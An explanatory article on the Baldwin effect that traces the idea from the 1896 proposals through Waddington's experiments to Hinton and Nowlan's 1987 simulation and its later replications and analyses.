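# Simulations of the Baldwin effect and of how evolution interacts with learning

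## What is the Baldwin effect?

The Baldwin effect is a proposed evolutionary process in which a useful behaviour that each animal at first has to learn for itself becomes partly or wholly inborn. Over many generations, natural selection favours genes that make the behaviour inborn, although parents never pass on what they have learned. The effect is named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, one of three people who published the idea in 1896. For most of the next century it remained a verbal argument, because breeding experiments that run for thousands of generations are rarely practical. A computer can simulate that many generations quickly, and in 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published a small simulation of the effect, which later researchers have extended and disputed.

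Suppose a poisonous plant starts to grow on a hillside where wild goats graze. A mouthful makes a goat ill, and a full meal kills it. Some goats learn to connect the plant's smell with the illness and avoid the plant from then on. These goats tend to survive and have kids, but the kids don't inherit what their parents learned, so each has to fall ill once to learn it. Now suppose one kid, because of a chance genetic difference, avoids the smell from birth. It loses no days to sickness and doesn't risk eating a fatal amount. If that advantage is large enough, the genes responsible will spread until the whole herd avoids the plant, even though hardly any living goat has tasted it.

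An animal's genotype is the genetic specification it inherits. Its phenotype is its body and behaviour, which develop from the genotype and from experience. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* describes the genotype as roughly the DNA and the phenotype as roughly the body. When a goat learns to avoid the plant, its phenotype changes but its genotype stays the same. An allele is one of the variants of a gene, and fitness is reproductive success.

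### The proposal of 1896

The idea arose from a dispute about heredity. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had argued that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, and many biologists of the 1890s still agreed. The German zoologist August Weismann argued that the cells that produce offspring are separate from the rest of the body, so changes in the body cannot affect them. *James Mark Baldwin, the Baldwin Effect, Organic Selection* (Green, 2014) recounts that Weismann cut the tails off several generations of mice, and their young grew tails as long as before. But if Weismann was right, biologists needed another explanation for why so many instincts look like old habits that have become hereditary.

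Baldwin and the English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan offered the same explanation at the same meeting of the New York Academy of Sciences, according to Radick's *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*. The American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn published a similar one a few months later.

The fullest argument is in Morgan's *On Modification and Variation* (1896). He reasoned that in settled conditions, natural selection removes any marked departure from the usual form. (Before the poisonous plant arrived, a goat that avoided such smells would only have missed good food.) When conditions change too fast for inherited variation to keep up, only the animals that can adjust during their own lives survive. Inherited variation in the direction of the adjustment is then a help rather than a handicap, and selection removes variation in the opposite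 direction because it hinders the adjustment. If the new conditions last for many generations, animals gradually come to inherit what each one once had to acquire. Morgan wrote that "plastic modification leads and germinal variation follows," where "germinal" means inherited.

Baldwin (1896), in *A New Factor in Evolution*, emphasized time more. He argued that learning keeps animals alive, which gives the species time to evolve the inherited variations that a complete instinct requires. He called this process organic selection. A year later, in *Organic Selection* (1897), a short statement written in consultation with the other two, Baldwin compared the learned adjustment to a screen behind which inherited variations of the same kind could build up. Osborn claimed less in *Ontogenic and Phylogenic Variation* (1896). He argued that individual adjustments come first and hereditary ones follow,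 but he thought it extremely difficult to tell whether selection or Lamarck's principle caused the second step.

That open question distinguishes the Baldwin effect from Lamarckian inheritance. If two goats have identical genes and only one ever meets the plant and learns to avoid it, Lamarck's theory predicts that her kids will avoid the plant more readily than her twin's kids. Baldwin's predicts no difference, because both mothers pass on the same alleles, and the herd changes only because goats with some alleles leave more kids than goats with others. Lamarckian inheritance would need some mechanism for turning changes in an animal into changes in its DNA, and Turney points out that the Baldwin effect doesn't need one.

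A kid might also avoid the plant because it follows its mother and eats what she eats. Baldwin called this social heredity. It is neither genetic nor Lamarckian, and Green argues that Baldwin was more interested in it than in how habits become instincts.

### Two phases, and what each of them needs

The name "Baldwin effect" dates from 1953, when the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson decided that "organic selection" had come to mean too many things. Simpson's definition, which Radick quotes in full, has three steps: individuals acquire a useful modification that is not hereditary; genetic factors that produce a similar characteristic occur in the population; and natural selection spreads those factors. Simulations usually merge the second and third steps, which leaves two phases. Selection first favours learners, and then the learned trait becomes innate.

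The first phase can only happen if the behaviour is useful and at least some animals can learn it before lacking it kills them. If one bite of the plant were always fatal, no goat could learn from experience to avoid it, and the process would never start.

The second phase has more requirements. The plant has to stay poisonous, and keep its smell, for as long as the genetic change takes. Alleles that produce the avoidance without experience have to exist or arise by mutation. And a goat that avoids the plant from birth has to do better than one that learns to. Critics have challenged this last requirement most strongly. Green objects that if learning already keeps the goats alive, it has also removed the pressure on them to evolve an instinct. The usual reply is that learning has disadvantages, but Green regards appeals to hypothetical disadvantages as an ad hoc rescue of a flagging theory.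 For the goats the disadvantage is real, since every kid is poisoned before it learns to avoid the plant. Turney makes the same point about snakes, which an animal does better to avoid by instinct than by trial and error. But a behaviour that animals learn quickly and safely might never become instinctive, so the reply has to be justified for each case.

The two phases must also be connected. Goats might learn to avoid the plant, and an instinct to avoid it might later spread just as fast as it would have among goats unable to learn. Simpson's three steps allow this, but it would be two ordinary episodes of selection, one after the other. For Baldwin, the connection was that the herd would have died out without learning, before the instinct could arise. A simulation can test for a connection directly by running a second population that is identical except that it cannot learn.

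Simpson accepted that the process was possible but doubted that the right circumstances occurred together often enough for it to matter much in evolution. Fifty years later, the philosopher Paul Griffiths wrote in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect* that Simpson was probably right.

### Waddington's flies

In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, published in the same year as Simpson's article, the British biologist Conrad Waddington (1953) described an experiment in which a trait that at first needed an outside trigger came to appear without one. He heated fruit fly pupae to 40 °C for four hours. About a third of them (747 of 2,213) grew into flies with a broken or missing cross-vein in the wing. Untreated flies of the same stock never showed the defect. He bred only from the flies that responded to the heat, heated their offspring in the same way, and repeated this for more than twenty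 generations, by which time the heat produced the defect in about 97 per cent of the flies.

In each generation Waddington also left some pupae of this line untreated. All those he examined in the first thirteen generations grew normal wings. A few flies with defective wings appeared in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up one or two per cent. He bred these flies together and, by further selection, obtained four lines in which 67 to 95 per cent of the flies had the defect at an ordinary 25 °C. He called the process genetic assimilation, a term that writers on simulations commonly use for the second phase of the Baldwin effect.

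Lamarck's principle does not explain the result. Waddington gave a parallel line of flies the same heat treatment but bred only from those that kept normal wings, and their untreated relatives did not develop the defect. His crosses indicated that several genes were involved, and he suggested that their effects add up and the defect appears once the total passes a threshold. Breeding from the flies that responded to heat would then raise the total each generation until some flies passed the threshold without heat.

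The flies learned nothing, and the defect, which Waddington picked arbitrarily, did them no good. So the experiment bears only on the second phase. It shows what can happen under a breeder's very strict selection, but is little evidence of how often it happens in the wild. It also shows, as the goat story does not, that an innate trait can arise as a by-product of selection for a strong response to the trigger. The defect first appeared in untreated flies before Waddington had bred from any untreated fly. Something similar could happen to the goats if the alleles that make a goat quick to learn about the plant do so by making it slightly wary of the smell to begin with.

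### Two reasons to learn

People often explain learning as a response to an unpredictable world. Suppose the poisonous plant smells different in every valley, or a new species replaces it every few years. An inborn aversion to one smell would be out of date before it could spread, and goats would still need to learn. Morgan already noted that variable conditions favour plasticity and uniform ones favour fixed traits. Radick reports that the English anatomist Ray Lankester went further around 1900, arguing that over the long run larger brains had let learning take over from instinct, the reverse of the change Baldwin is famous for.

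The Baldwin effect depends on a different reason, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993) keep separate in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Here the environment is perfectly predictable, but the right genotype is hard to find. The philosopher David Papineau describes the typical case as a behaviour with several components, each depending on its own genes, that brings no advantage until all the components are in place. If inborn avoidance of the plant takes five alleles, each carried independently by one goat in ten, then one goat in 100,000 has the full set, and mating will break up the set in most of its kids. A goat with four of the alleles has no advantage over a goat with none, because both eat the plant and die.

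Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape. Every possible genotype is a point on a map, similar genotypes lie close together, and the height of each point is its fitness. Selection tends to move a population uphill. For goats that cannot learn, the map is a flat plain with a single spike and no slope leading to it. Learning makes the ground around the spike slope up towards it. A goat with four of the alleles has only one component left to learn, so it learns sooner and suffers less than a goat that has to learn four. Selection can then move the population up the slope towards the spike.

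Learning persists under the first account as long as the environment keeps changing, but under the second it can make itself unnecessary if the environment stays the same.

### Genetic algorithms and neural networks

To run this on a computer a programmer needs a stand-in for evolution and a stand-in for the learning animal. For evolution the usual choice is a genetic algorithm, a method that the American computer scientist John Holland developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Mitchell and Forrest give its simplest form. The program creates a population of random strings, often of 0s and 1s, in which each position is a gene and each symbol an allele. It then calculates the fitness of every string and builds a new population in three operations:

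- Selection decides which strings reproduce and how often. One version discards the worse half and copies the rest twice; another gives each string offspring in proportion to its fitness.
- Crossover swaps parts of two parents. If 110010 and 001111 exchange their last three symbols, the results are 110111 and 001010.
- Mutation changes a symbol here and there at random.

The program then returns to the fitness calculation. Each round is one generation.

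The animal is often a neural network, a set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A toy goat could have two inputs, hunger and the smell of the plant, and one output. If both inputs are 1 and the weights are +1 for hunger and −0.2 for smell, the weighted sum is 0.8. The goat eats because the sum is above zero. It falls ill, and learning lowers the weight on smell to −1.5. With the same inputs, the sum is now −0.5, so the goat does not eat the plant.

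In a Baldwinian simulation, the genome holds the starting weight, so the kids begin at −0.2, give or take a mutation, whatever their parent has learned. Some programmers instead copy the learned weight, −1.5, back into the genome, but that is Lamarckian inheritance. A kid that starts at −0.9 has very little left to learn, and one that starts below −1 never touches the plant. If starting weights fall over the generations because goats that learn sooner leave more kids, the Baldwin effect has occurred.

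In these models, a behaviour is what an agent does in a given situation, such as eating or walking on. A goal is the standard by which the agent's learning counts an outcome as good or bad, and the word doesn't imply a conscious purpose. Radick describes Morgan's experiments with newborn chicks, which instinctively pecked at any caterpillar, found one sort nasty, and afterwards took only the other sort. Pecking was an innate behaviour, avoiding the nasty sort was a learned behaviour, and the distaste the chicks learned from was an innate goal. Such goals stand in for fitness because, as Turney observes, no animal can work out whether a given act will raise its reproductive success. It relies instead on something simpler, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, and how well that works depends on the environment. Genes can therefore keep a goat from the poisonous plant either through starting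 weights that make it turn away at once or through a goal that counts illness as bad, so that the goat learns to avoid the plant. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, evolution could use only the first way.

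## How did Hinton and Nowlan show that learning can guide evolution?

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme case, an organism whose small neural network is useless unless all 20 of its connections are correct. A network with 19 correct connections is worth no more than one with none. They compared the good network to a needle in a haystack, and learning to a companion who needs to tell the searcher only when he is getting close.

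They called the case unrealistic, and used it because the arithmetic is clear. A reader can work through most of it by hand.

### The model

Each organism has 20 genes, one for each possible connection in its network. Each gene has one of three alleles. The allele 1 puts the connection in, 0 leaves it out, and "?", the plastic allele, puts in a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible wirings is useful. Which one it is doesn't affect the results, so later writers take it to be all 1s, which makes 1 the correct allele and 0 the wrong one.

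The organism learns by guessing, setting all its switches at random on each trial, as if tossing a coin for each. If the switches and the inborn connections together make the good network, it stops guessing and keeps those settings for life. Otherwise it tries again, up to 1,000 times. It doesn't remember which combinations have failed, and it can't tell when a guess was nearly right. Switches can't correct a wrong inborn connection, so an organism with even one 0 fails all 1,000 trials.

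Fitness depends on how early the organism succeeds:

fitness = 1 + 19n/1000

Here n is the number of trials left after success. An organism that inherits twenty 1s doesn't need to guess, so n is 1,000 and its fitness is 20. One that succeeds on trial 400 has 600 trials left and a fitness of 12.4. One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Each guess lowers fitness by 0.019, so the formula includes a cost of learning, the fitness an organism loses by having to learn something instead of being born with it.

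The population has 1,000 members. In the first generation, each gene has a 25 per cent chance of being 1, a 25 per cent chance of being 0 and a 50 per cent chance of being "?". *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) describes how the program produces each later generation. The program carries out 1,000 matings, each producing one child. For each mating, it draws two different parents, with chances proportional to their fitness, and cuts their strings of 20 genes at one of the 19 possible places, chosen at random. The child gets the first parent's genes up to the cut and the second parent's genes after it. There is no mutation. A child inherits a "?" as a "?", regardless of how its parent set that switch. The original simulation ran for 50 generations.

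### The first generation by hand

An organism can succeed only if none of its 20 genes is a 0. The chance of that is 0.75^20, or about 0.0032, so about three of the first thousand organisms can succeed. Their genes are all either 1 or "?", and since "?" was twice as common as 1 at the start, an average of about 13 of the 20 are plastic.

With Q plastic alleles, each guess succeeds with probability 2^−Q, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 guesses is 1 − (1 − 2^−Q)^1000. For Q = 13, one guess in 8,192 succeeds on average, and the chance of success over a lifetime is about 11 per cent. Three such organisms would together produce, on average, about a third of a success per generation.

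That is a little too low, because the organisms don't all have 13 plastic alleles. About a third have 12 or fewer, and they produce nearly four-fifths of the successes. At Q = 10, the lifetime chance of success is 62 per cent. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, adds up the chances for every possible Q and gets 0.000558 per organism, or 0.56 successful learners on average in a population of 1,000. A first generation therefore has no successful learner 57 per cent of the time.

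Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, expected about two per generation, which is what the formula gives for an organism with ten plastic alleles. The whole population does average ten, but organisms without a 0 average more, because "?" fills most of the places where a 0 might have been.

On any one guess by an organism in the first generation, each connection has a one-half chance of being right. A quarter of the time the gene is a 1, and another quarter of the time it is a "?" and the organism guesses correctly. A single guess therefore has the same chance of hitting the good network, one in 2^20, as a new organism with random genes and no plastic alleles. A thousand learners with a thousand guesses each get about a million tries per generation, compared with a thousand tries for a thousand non-learners. By this count, Hinton and Nowlan were right to claim that a learning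 trial can be "almost as helpful to the evolutionary search" as making and testing a new organism. It is only "almost" as helpful because some of the million tries would be repeat hits by the same organism, which needs only one. They added that a trial is much faster than producing an organism and takes much less energy.

### How one success spreads

Even an average of half a successful learner per generation can change a population, because a successful learner mates far more often than the other organisms. On average it has about 11 plastic alleles and a fitness of about 11, while everyone around it has a fitness of 1. Since the program draws parents in proportion to fitness, the learner takes part in about 22 of the next 1,000 matings, compared with two for an ordinary organism.

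Most of the 22 children fail because each inherits a block of genes from the other, unsuccessful parent, who very probably carries several 0s. But the cut can fall anywhere, and when it falls close to one end, a child may inherit only a few genes from that parent. The chance of avoiding a 0 is 75 per cent if the child inherits one such gene and 24 per cent if it inherits five. Averaged over all 19 cuts, the chance is about 16 per cent, so three or four of the 22 children have no 0.

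These three or four children are much like their successful parent, with about four genes replaced. They have about as many switches to set as it had, and each child has roughly one chance in three of setting them correctly, so the parent has, on average, slightly more than one successful child. Its line might still die out by chance, but otherwise the number of successful learners grows from one generation to the next.

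Growth speeds up once successful learners begin to mate with each other. Neither parent has a 0, so none of their children can have one. In Belew's runs of the model, the allele frequencies hardly change for the first several generations, although a few organisms are already succeeding. Then two of them mate, and within a few generations their descendants replace the rest. When Harvey ran the model, the change typically came between generations 5 and 15. Ten generations after the first successful learner appeared, half or more of the population's genes usually came from it.

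The twentyfold difference in fitness isn't essential. When Harvey used a fitness range of 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 20, the change usually came later, at around generation 50, but it was just as abrupt.

### From a spike to a slope

In this model, the fitness landscape is a plain at height 1 with a spike that reaches 20, and learning creates a slope between them. The table shows Harvey's calculated average fitness for organisms with no 0 alleles, along with their chance of finding the good network within 1,000 guesses.

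| Plastic alleles (the rest are 1s) | Switch settings to search | Chance of success in a lifetime | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain | 20.0 |
| 5 | 32 | almost certain | 19.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 39% | 5.0 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

An organism with 11 plastic alleles, the average for a first success, is on a steep part of this slope. A descendant with a 1 in place of one "?" has one fewer switch to set, so its average fitness is 7.9 instead of 5.0.

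The slope flattens near the top, where going from five plastic alleles to none adds only 0.6 to a fitness of 19.4. Hinton and Nowlan remarked that selection hardly favours fixing the last few connections in the genes, because an organism can learn them in a few trials.

The slope also doesn't reach the spike from every side. A genotype with nineteen 1s and one 0 differs from the perfect one in a single gene, yet its fitness is 1, the same as that of a genotype made entirely of 0s, because learning can change only the plastic alleles. Selection therefore can't bring a population to the slope, and some members have to be there already by chance. Three in a thousand are at the start of this simulation, and only because half of all the alleles are plastic.

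### What happened with and without learning

In the run that Hinton and Nowlan published, the wrong alleles vanished at about generation 20, according to Houghton (2024) in *Cooperation as well as learning*. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the final frequencies as about 55 per cent for the correct allele (1) and 45 per cent for the plastic allele ("?"). The correct allele had started at 25 per cent and the plastic allele at 50. An average organism at the end was born with eleven correct connections and had nine to set by learning, and Turney puts its expected fitness at about 11.6. Researchers later disagreed about why the plastic alleles persisted.

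Populations that could not learn never solved the problem, which is unsurprising because 50 generations of 1,000 organisms could try at most 50,000 of the million possibilities, or less than 5 per cent. Hinton and Nowlan wrote that they had chosen the problem to be extremely difficult for evolution alone.

Hinton and Nowlan gave another reason why evolution failed without learning, but it has held up less well. They argued that even if a perfect genotype appeared, mating would break it apart. A perfect organism would almost always mate with an imperfect one and would leave, on average, less than one perfect child. With learning, they argued, a good genotype leaves more than one good child, so it can spread.

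The British biologist John Maynard Smith, whom Hinton and Nowlan thank for discussions, took up the same argument in *When learning guides evolution* (1987), a commentary in *Nature*. According to Fontanari and Santos, he began with the old problem of whether natural selection can explain complex structures that are of no value until they are complete. He then asked how populations without learning would fare with the 20 connections.

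Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, quote Maynard Smith's answer. In a sexual population of 1,000 where half the alleles are correct, a perfect individual would arise about once in 1,000 generations, and its offspring would lose the perfect combination again. "In effect, a sexual population would never evolve the correct settings," he concluded. An asexual population of many millions would probably already contain a perfect individual. Its offspring would be exact copies, and selection would soon establish them. On this view, sex causes part of the difficulty, and learning lets sexual organisms get around it.

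Santos and colleagues showed with a short calculation that the claim about mating is wrong for the case he described. A perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it takes part in about 39 of the next 1,000 matings. The program cuts the genes in only one place. If the child gets one gene from the imperfect parent, that gene is correct half the time, and if the child gets two, both are correct a quarter of the time. Averaged over all 19 possible cuts, the chance of a perfect child is about one in 19. Thirty-nine matings therefore produce about two perfect children, and the genotype spreads quickly. When Santos and colleagues ran such populations, some solved the problem without learning.

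The case for learning must therefore rest on how it helps the search. A first generation of 1,000 non-learners, with half their alleles correct on average, has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a perfect individual. The same number of learners can be expected to produce 0.56 successes, nearly 600 times as many. This advantage doesn't depend on what mating does to a perfect genotype.

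The two papers of 1987 also persuaded many people outside biology. Santos and colleagues report that the philosopher Daniel Dennett said in 2003 that he and many other scholars had thought the papers showed clearly how and why the Baldwin effect worked.

### How far the argument reaches

The main limitation, which Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged, is that learning helps evolution in their model because evolution alone searches so badly there. On a landscape with ordinary hills, where each small improvement brings some benefit, selection can climb without help. They admitted that a single spike is an extreme case, and that it is hard to tell what natural landscapes would look like for organisms that could not adapt during their lives. They thought that simulating simple networks that don't learn might help answer this question, but such simulations involve so many simplifying assumptions that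 their relevance to biology is hard to judge.

Hinton and Nowlan concluded that biologists who believe natural landscapes have nice hills even without learning and development will find the Baldwin effect of little interest, while those who doubt it should think the effect important. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the obvious reason to believe in the hills is that evolution works. But the organisms that evolve also learn and develop, so evolution's success doesn't show that the hills would be there without those processes.

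That is a fair reply, but it only leaves the possibility open. Fontanari and Santos take the standard view that structures which are useless until complete are unlikely to exist in nature, because complex organs evolved from simpler ones that were already useful, sometimes for a different purpose. If they are right, evolution rarely faces the kind of problem that learning helps solve in the model.

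Another of the model's simplifications, that each gene controls one connection, matters less. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that learning would still improve the path for evolution if each gene influenced large numbers of connections. This more realistic arrangement would cause trouble for Lamarckian inheritance, though. In the simple model, a parent could pass on what it learned if the program replaced each "?" with the setting the parent had found. If many genes jointly affected many connections, through development as well as learning, passing on what a parent learned would require working backwards from the improved brain to the genetic changes that would produce it. They point out that this is very hard to compute even when the desired result is known.

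Hinton and Nowlan also thought the same argument applies to an embryo that adjusts itself as it grows. Genes can specify the ingredients of an adaptive process and let it reach the right result, and in later generations genes can specify more of that result directly. They cited Waddington's ideas from the 1940s for this.

The simulated learning is crude, because the organisms guess at random instead of improving with experience as real animals do. Belew treats the guessing as a lower limit on what a realistic learning method would achieve. Hinton and Nowlan went further and wrote that a more sophisticated method "only strengthens the argument" for the importance of the Baldwin effect. That is plausible for the first phase of the effect, since better learners would succeed from genotypes further from the spike, but it is doubtful for the second. An organism that could set ten switches as fast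 as these set two would gain very little from having them set at birth, so the flat top of the slope would be much wider.

### Knowing when to stop

The organism in the model has one ability that doesn't come from its 20 genes, which is to recognize when it has found the good network and stop guessing. Without this ability, it would guess again on the next trial and lose the right settings.

Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that learning is effective only if the organism can recognise success, or at least improvement, so this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can start. From this they concluded that some properties that genes now specify may once have been "behavioral goals of the organism's ancestors." In the example of the goats, each ancestor learned from feeling ill what its descendants do by instinct.

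Belew thought the argument sounded almost Lamarckian, and perhaps absurd if it means that an animal knows when its brain is correctly wired. He found it much more reasonable that an animal can tell when it has found something good. For example, a goat needs a stomach that makes it feel sick when it eats poison, but it doesn't need to know anything about its neurons.

In the model, every organism can also recognize the network that increases fitness, and none settles on a bad network by mistake. The programmer builds in this ability, so it is the same in every generation and no gene can change what counts as success. Four years later, David Ackley and Michael Littman removed this restriction in an artificial world where each agent inherited its own standard of success, which could evolve and could be wrong.

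## Did learned solutions become innate in Hinton and Nowlan's model?

Learned solutions became only partly innate. When Hinton and Nowlan's published run stopped after 50 generations, selection had removed the wrong alleles, but an average organism still had to learn nine of its 20 connections, so genetic assimilation was at best half finished.

Fontanari and Santos argue that graphs of this kind show only that selection favours plastic alleles, and therefore learning, which they call "not exactly an extraordinary result". In their view, a simulation demonstrates the Baldwin effect only if the plastic alleles also disappear.

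This is stricter than the usual definition, which allows a trait to become partly innate, but some arithmetic supports their suspicion. The correct allele rose from 25 to 55 per cent, and much of that rise can happen without genetic assimilation. The first organism to succeed already has about nine correct alleles out of 20, on average. Once its descendants take over, about 45 per cent of the population's alleles are correct, although no line of organisms has yet replaced a learned connection with an inborn one. Genetic assimilation then has to explain only the rise from nine correct alleles to eleven. In about one run in five, the first organism to succeed already has eleven or more, so the published run might contain no genetic assimilation at all.

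### Why the question marks persisted

Hinton and Nowlan attributed the remaining plastic alleles to weak selection. An organism with one plastic allele needs two guesses on average, which lowers a fitness of 20 by 0.038, or about 0.2 per cent. Going from five plastic alleles to four cuts the average from 32 guesses to 16 and raises fitness by 1.6 per cent, about eight times as much.

The table gives the advantage Harvey calculated at each step. The last column shows how long selection of that strength would take to spread a correct allele from 50 to 99 per cent of the population if chance played no part.

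| Plastic alleles | Guesses saved, on average | Gain in fitness | Generations from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 2 | 0.19% | 2,400 |
| 3 to 2 | 4 | 0.38% | 1,200 |
| 4 to 3 | 8 | 0.77% | 600 |
| 5 to 4 | 16 | 1.6% | 300 |
| 6 to 5 | 32 | 3.2% | 140 |
| 8 to 7 | 123 | 15% | 30 |

Fifty generations are therefore far too few to show what happens to the last connections. At 0.19 per cent per generation, a correct allele would spread from 50 per cent of the population to 52 per cent in that time.

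Belew replicated the model and ran it for longer. The plastic alleles fell to about 30 per cent, or six per organism, and were still at that level after 500 generations. He calculated that an organism with five plastic alleles can expect only about 3 per cent more offspring than the rest of the population if they all have six. He concluded that the plastic alleles were declining towards zero, but extremely slowly.

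That doesn't fit his own figure. A 3 per cent advantage compounds, and as the table shows, it should carry an allele through most of the population in about 140 generations. If the plastic alleles stayed at six per organism for hundreds of generations, weak selection can't be the whole explanation, and something must have stopped selection from working on them.

Harvey found what it probably was. At some of the 20 positions, no correct allele is left for selection to favour.

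This happens in two stages. The first is hitchhiking, in which an allele spreads because it shares a genome with beneficial alleles. When the first successful learner's descendants take over the population, they carry its whole pattern of 1s and question marks, including question marks at positions where a 1 would have been slightly better. At those positions, the question mark becomes the common allele and the 1 becomes rare.

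The second stage is genetic drift, the random change in an allele's frequency that occurs because some organisms happen to leave more offspring than others. If 300 of the 1,000 organisms have the correct allele at some position, chance alone typically raises or lowers that number by about 14 in a generation. Selection of 0.19 per cent adds less than half an organism. Over many generations, the gains from selection add up while the random changes partly cancel, but a rare allele may disappear before then, and it can't return because the model has no mutation.

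Harvey compared selection with drift using the quantity 2sN, where s is the advantage in the table (as a fraction) and N is the size of the population. When 2sN is well below 1, drift decides which allele wins, and when it is well above 1, selection usually does. It is 3.8 for the last plastic allele and 31 for the step from five to four, so selection should usually favour the correct allele successfully if both alleles start out common. But hitchhiking can make the correct allele rare, which lowers its chance of taking over. By a standard formula of population genetics, a correct allele that has fallen to 5 per cent of the population has only an 18 per cent chance of taking over if its advantage is 0.19 per cent, and a 79 per cent chance if its advantage is 1.6 per cent.

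Harvey ran the model 20 times for 500 generations each. At the end, 6 to 20 per cent of alleles were still plastic, with an average of 11 per cent, or about two connections per organism. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one position had a "?" in every organism, so a fully innate solution had become impossible. In four runs, all 20 positions had settled on a single allele, and evolution had stopped. So Belew was wrong to expect plastic alleles to decline slowly to zero, at least in a population of this size without mutation.

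These runs also produced much more genetic assimilation than the original one did, but the process did not finish. An average organism ended with about 18 innate connections, compared with about nine in a typical first successful organism.

The three sets of results still don't agree on the numbers. Harvey could not account for the 45 per cent in the original graph, and suggested that the program had a quirk or that the hand-drawn graph was only meant as a rough indication. The shorter run may explain part of the gap, but Belew's 30 per cent after 500 generations is also outside the range of Harvey's 20 runs. Belew's program stored each allele as two binary digits and could cut between them, so crossover sometimes created a wrong allele from a "?" and a 1. It also used a less random selection routine. Nobody has shown that either difference explains the result. Stojić (2017), in *[Re] How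 learning can guide evolution*, published a reference implementation of the model with open code, which gives later researchers a common program to start from.

Mutation would change the outcome, because it can bring back a lost allele. By Harvey's analysis, a population of 1,000 stops settling permanently on one allele once the mutation rate exceeds about one in 2,000 per gene. But mutation also turns correct alleles back into plastic ones. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, simulated a related model in which organisms acquire each of ten traits either with certainty through a fixed allele or with a 50 per cent chance through a plastic one. Fixed alleles spread until mutation removed them as fast as selection added them. Their frequency then levelled off before the traits became fully innate, and it levelled off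 lower when the mutation rate was higher.

### Runs followed to the end

Fontanari and Santos ran the model under its original rules, without mutation, until all 1,000 organisms had the same genes. At that point, either every position holds the correct allele and the solution is wholly innate, or at least one position permanently holds a "?" or a 0. An allele or genotype has reached fixation when the whole population carries it.

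Fixation depends on chance, so they needed many runs. They stopped a run as soon as a "?" or a 0 reached fixation at any position, and they drew the number of guesses an organism needs from its probability distribution instead of simulating every guess. This let them do between 100,000 and 100 million runs for each setting.

In Fontanari and Santos's simulations with Hinton and Nowlan's settings, the solution became wholly innate in 16.7 per cent of runs. This took 2,026 generations on average, about 40 times the length of the original simulation. In the other runs, a "?" or a 0 became fixed, which made a fully innate solution impossible. In one run they show, this had happened by generation 91. At a rate of 16.7 per cent, about three of Harvey's 20 runs should have ended with a fully innate solution, but at most one did. A shortfall that large would occur by chance about one time in eight,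 so the two studies are compatible.

Without learning, they put the probability of a fully innate solution at about 9 × 10^−8, or one run in eleven million. That is too rare to measure directly, even with their shortcuts, so they measured the probability in populations that started with more correct alleles, fitted a curve (2 to the power 17.6 − 10.2/p, where p is the starting share of correct alleles) and extended it down to p = 0.25. The fit was very good above p = 0.34, but the estimate is an extrapolation and only its rough size matters. At face value, it implies that learning makes a fully innate solution nearly two million times as likely.

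So the model passes their strict test in one run out of six. Fontanari and Santos point out that other researchers had assumed this for 30 years without demonstrating it.

### Too much learning

The number of guesses an organism is allowed, G, has a large effect on whether the solution becomes innate. In a model with L genes, the chance of a fully innate solution is highest when G is about 2^(0.4L). For 20 genes that is about 256 guesses, well below the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan allowed.

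If the number of guesses allowed, G, is too small, hardly any organism learns the solution and the process never starts. Plastic alleles barely reduce fitness if G is too large, because each guess lowers fitness by 19/G. With 256 guesses, the last plastic allele lowers an organism's fitness by about 0.7 per cent, nearly four times as much as with 1,000. But the process is harder to start with 256 guesses, because an organism with eleven plastic alleles has a 12 per cent chance of learning the solution, compared with 39 per cent with 1,000.

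Belew remarked that the original settings were carefully chosen, because an organism with ten plastic alleles has 1,024 combinations to try and gets 1,000 guesses. These settings work well for getting organisms to learn but poorly for getting the solution into the genes. Fontanari and Santos take this as evidence against the charge that the settings were rigged to produce the Baldwin effect.

They tested whether evolution would find the better value of G, the number of guesses an organism is allowed, by adding a 21st gene that sets it. Starting values were spread evenly from 1 to 2,000. Among 100,000 runs that ended with a fully innate solution, the surviving values were disproportionately large. This is because fitness depends on the fraction of the allowance left unused. If two organisms both succeed on guess 100, one with an allowance of 200 has used half of it and gets a fitness of 10.5,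 while one with an allowance of 2,000 has used a twentieth and gets 19.05. The second also has many more chances to succeed. An individual therefore always does better with a larger G, although a population of such individuals is less likely to reach the state in which everyone has the maximum fitness of 20.

Part of this is an artefact, because the formula lets an organism have a longer learning period without any disadvantage. A real animal that spends longer learning usually loses food or time by doing so. But any way of learning that took less food or time would create the same conflict, since it would benefit the individual and weaken selection for an inborn solution.

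Fontanari and Santos also varied the initial mix of alleles. Learning helps greatly when correct alleles are rare and most of the rest are plastic. With 10 per cent correct alleles and 80 per cent plastic ones, they estimate the improvement at 24 orders of magnitude, though this relies on extrapolating their curve a long way. When nearly half the alleles are correct and very few are plastic, learning lowers the chance of a fully innate solution.

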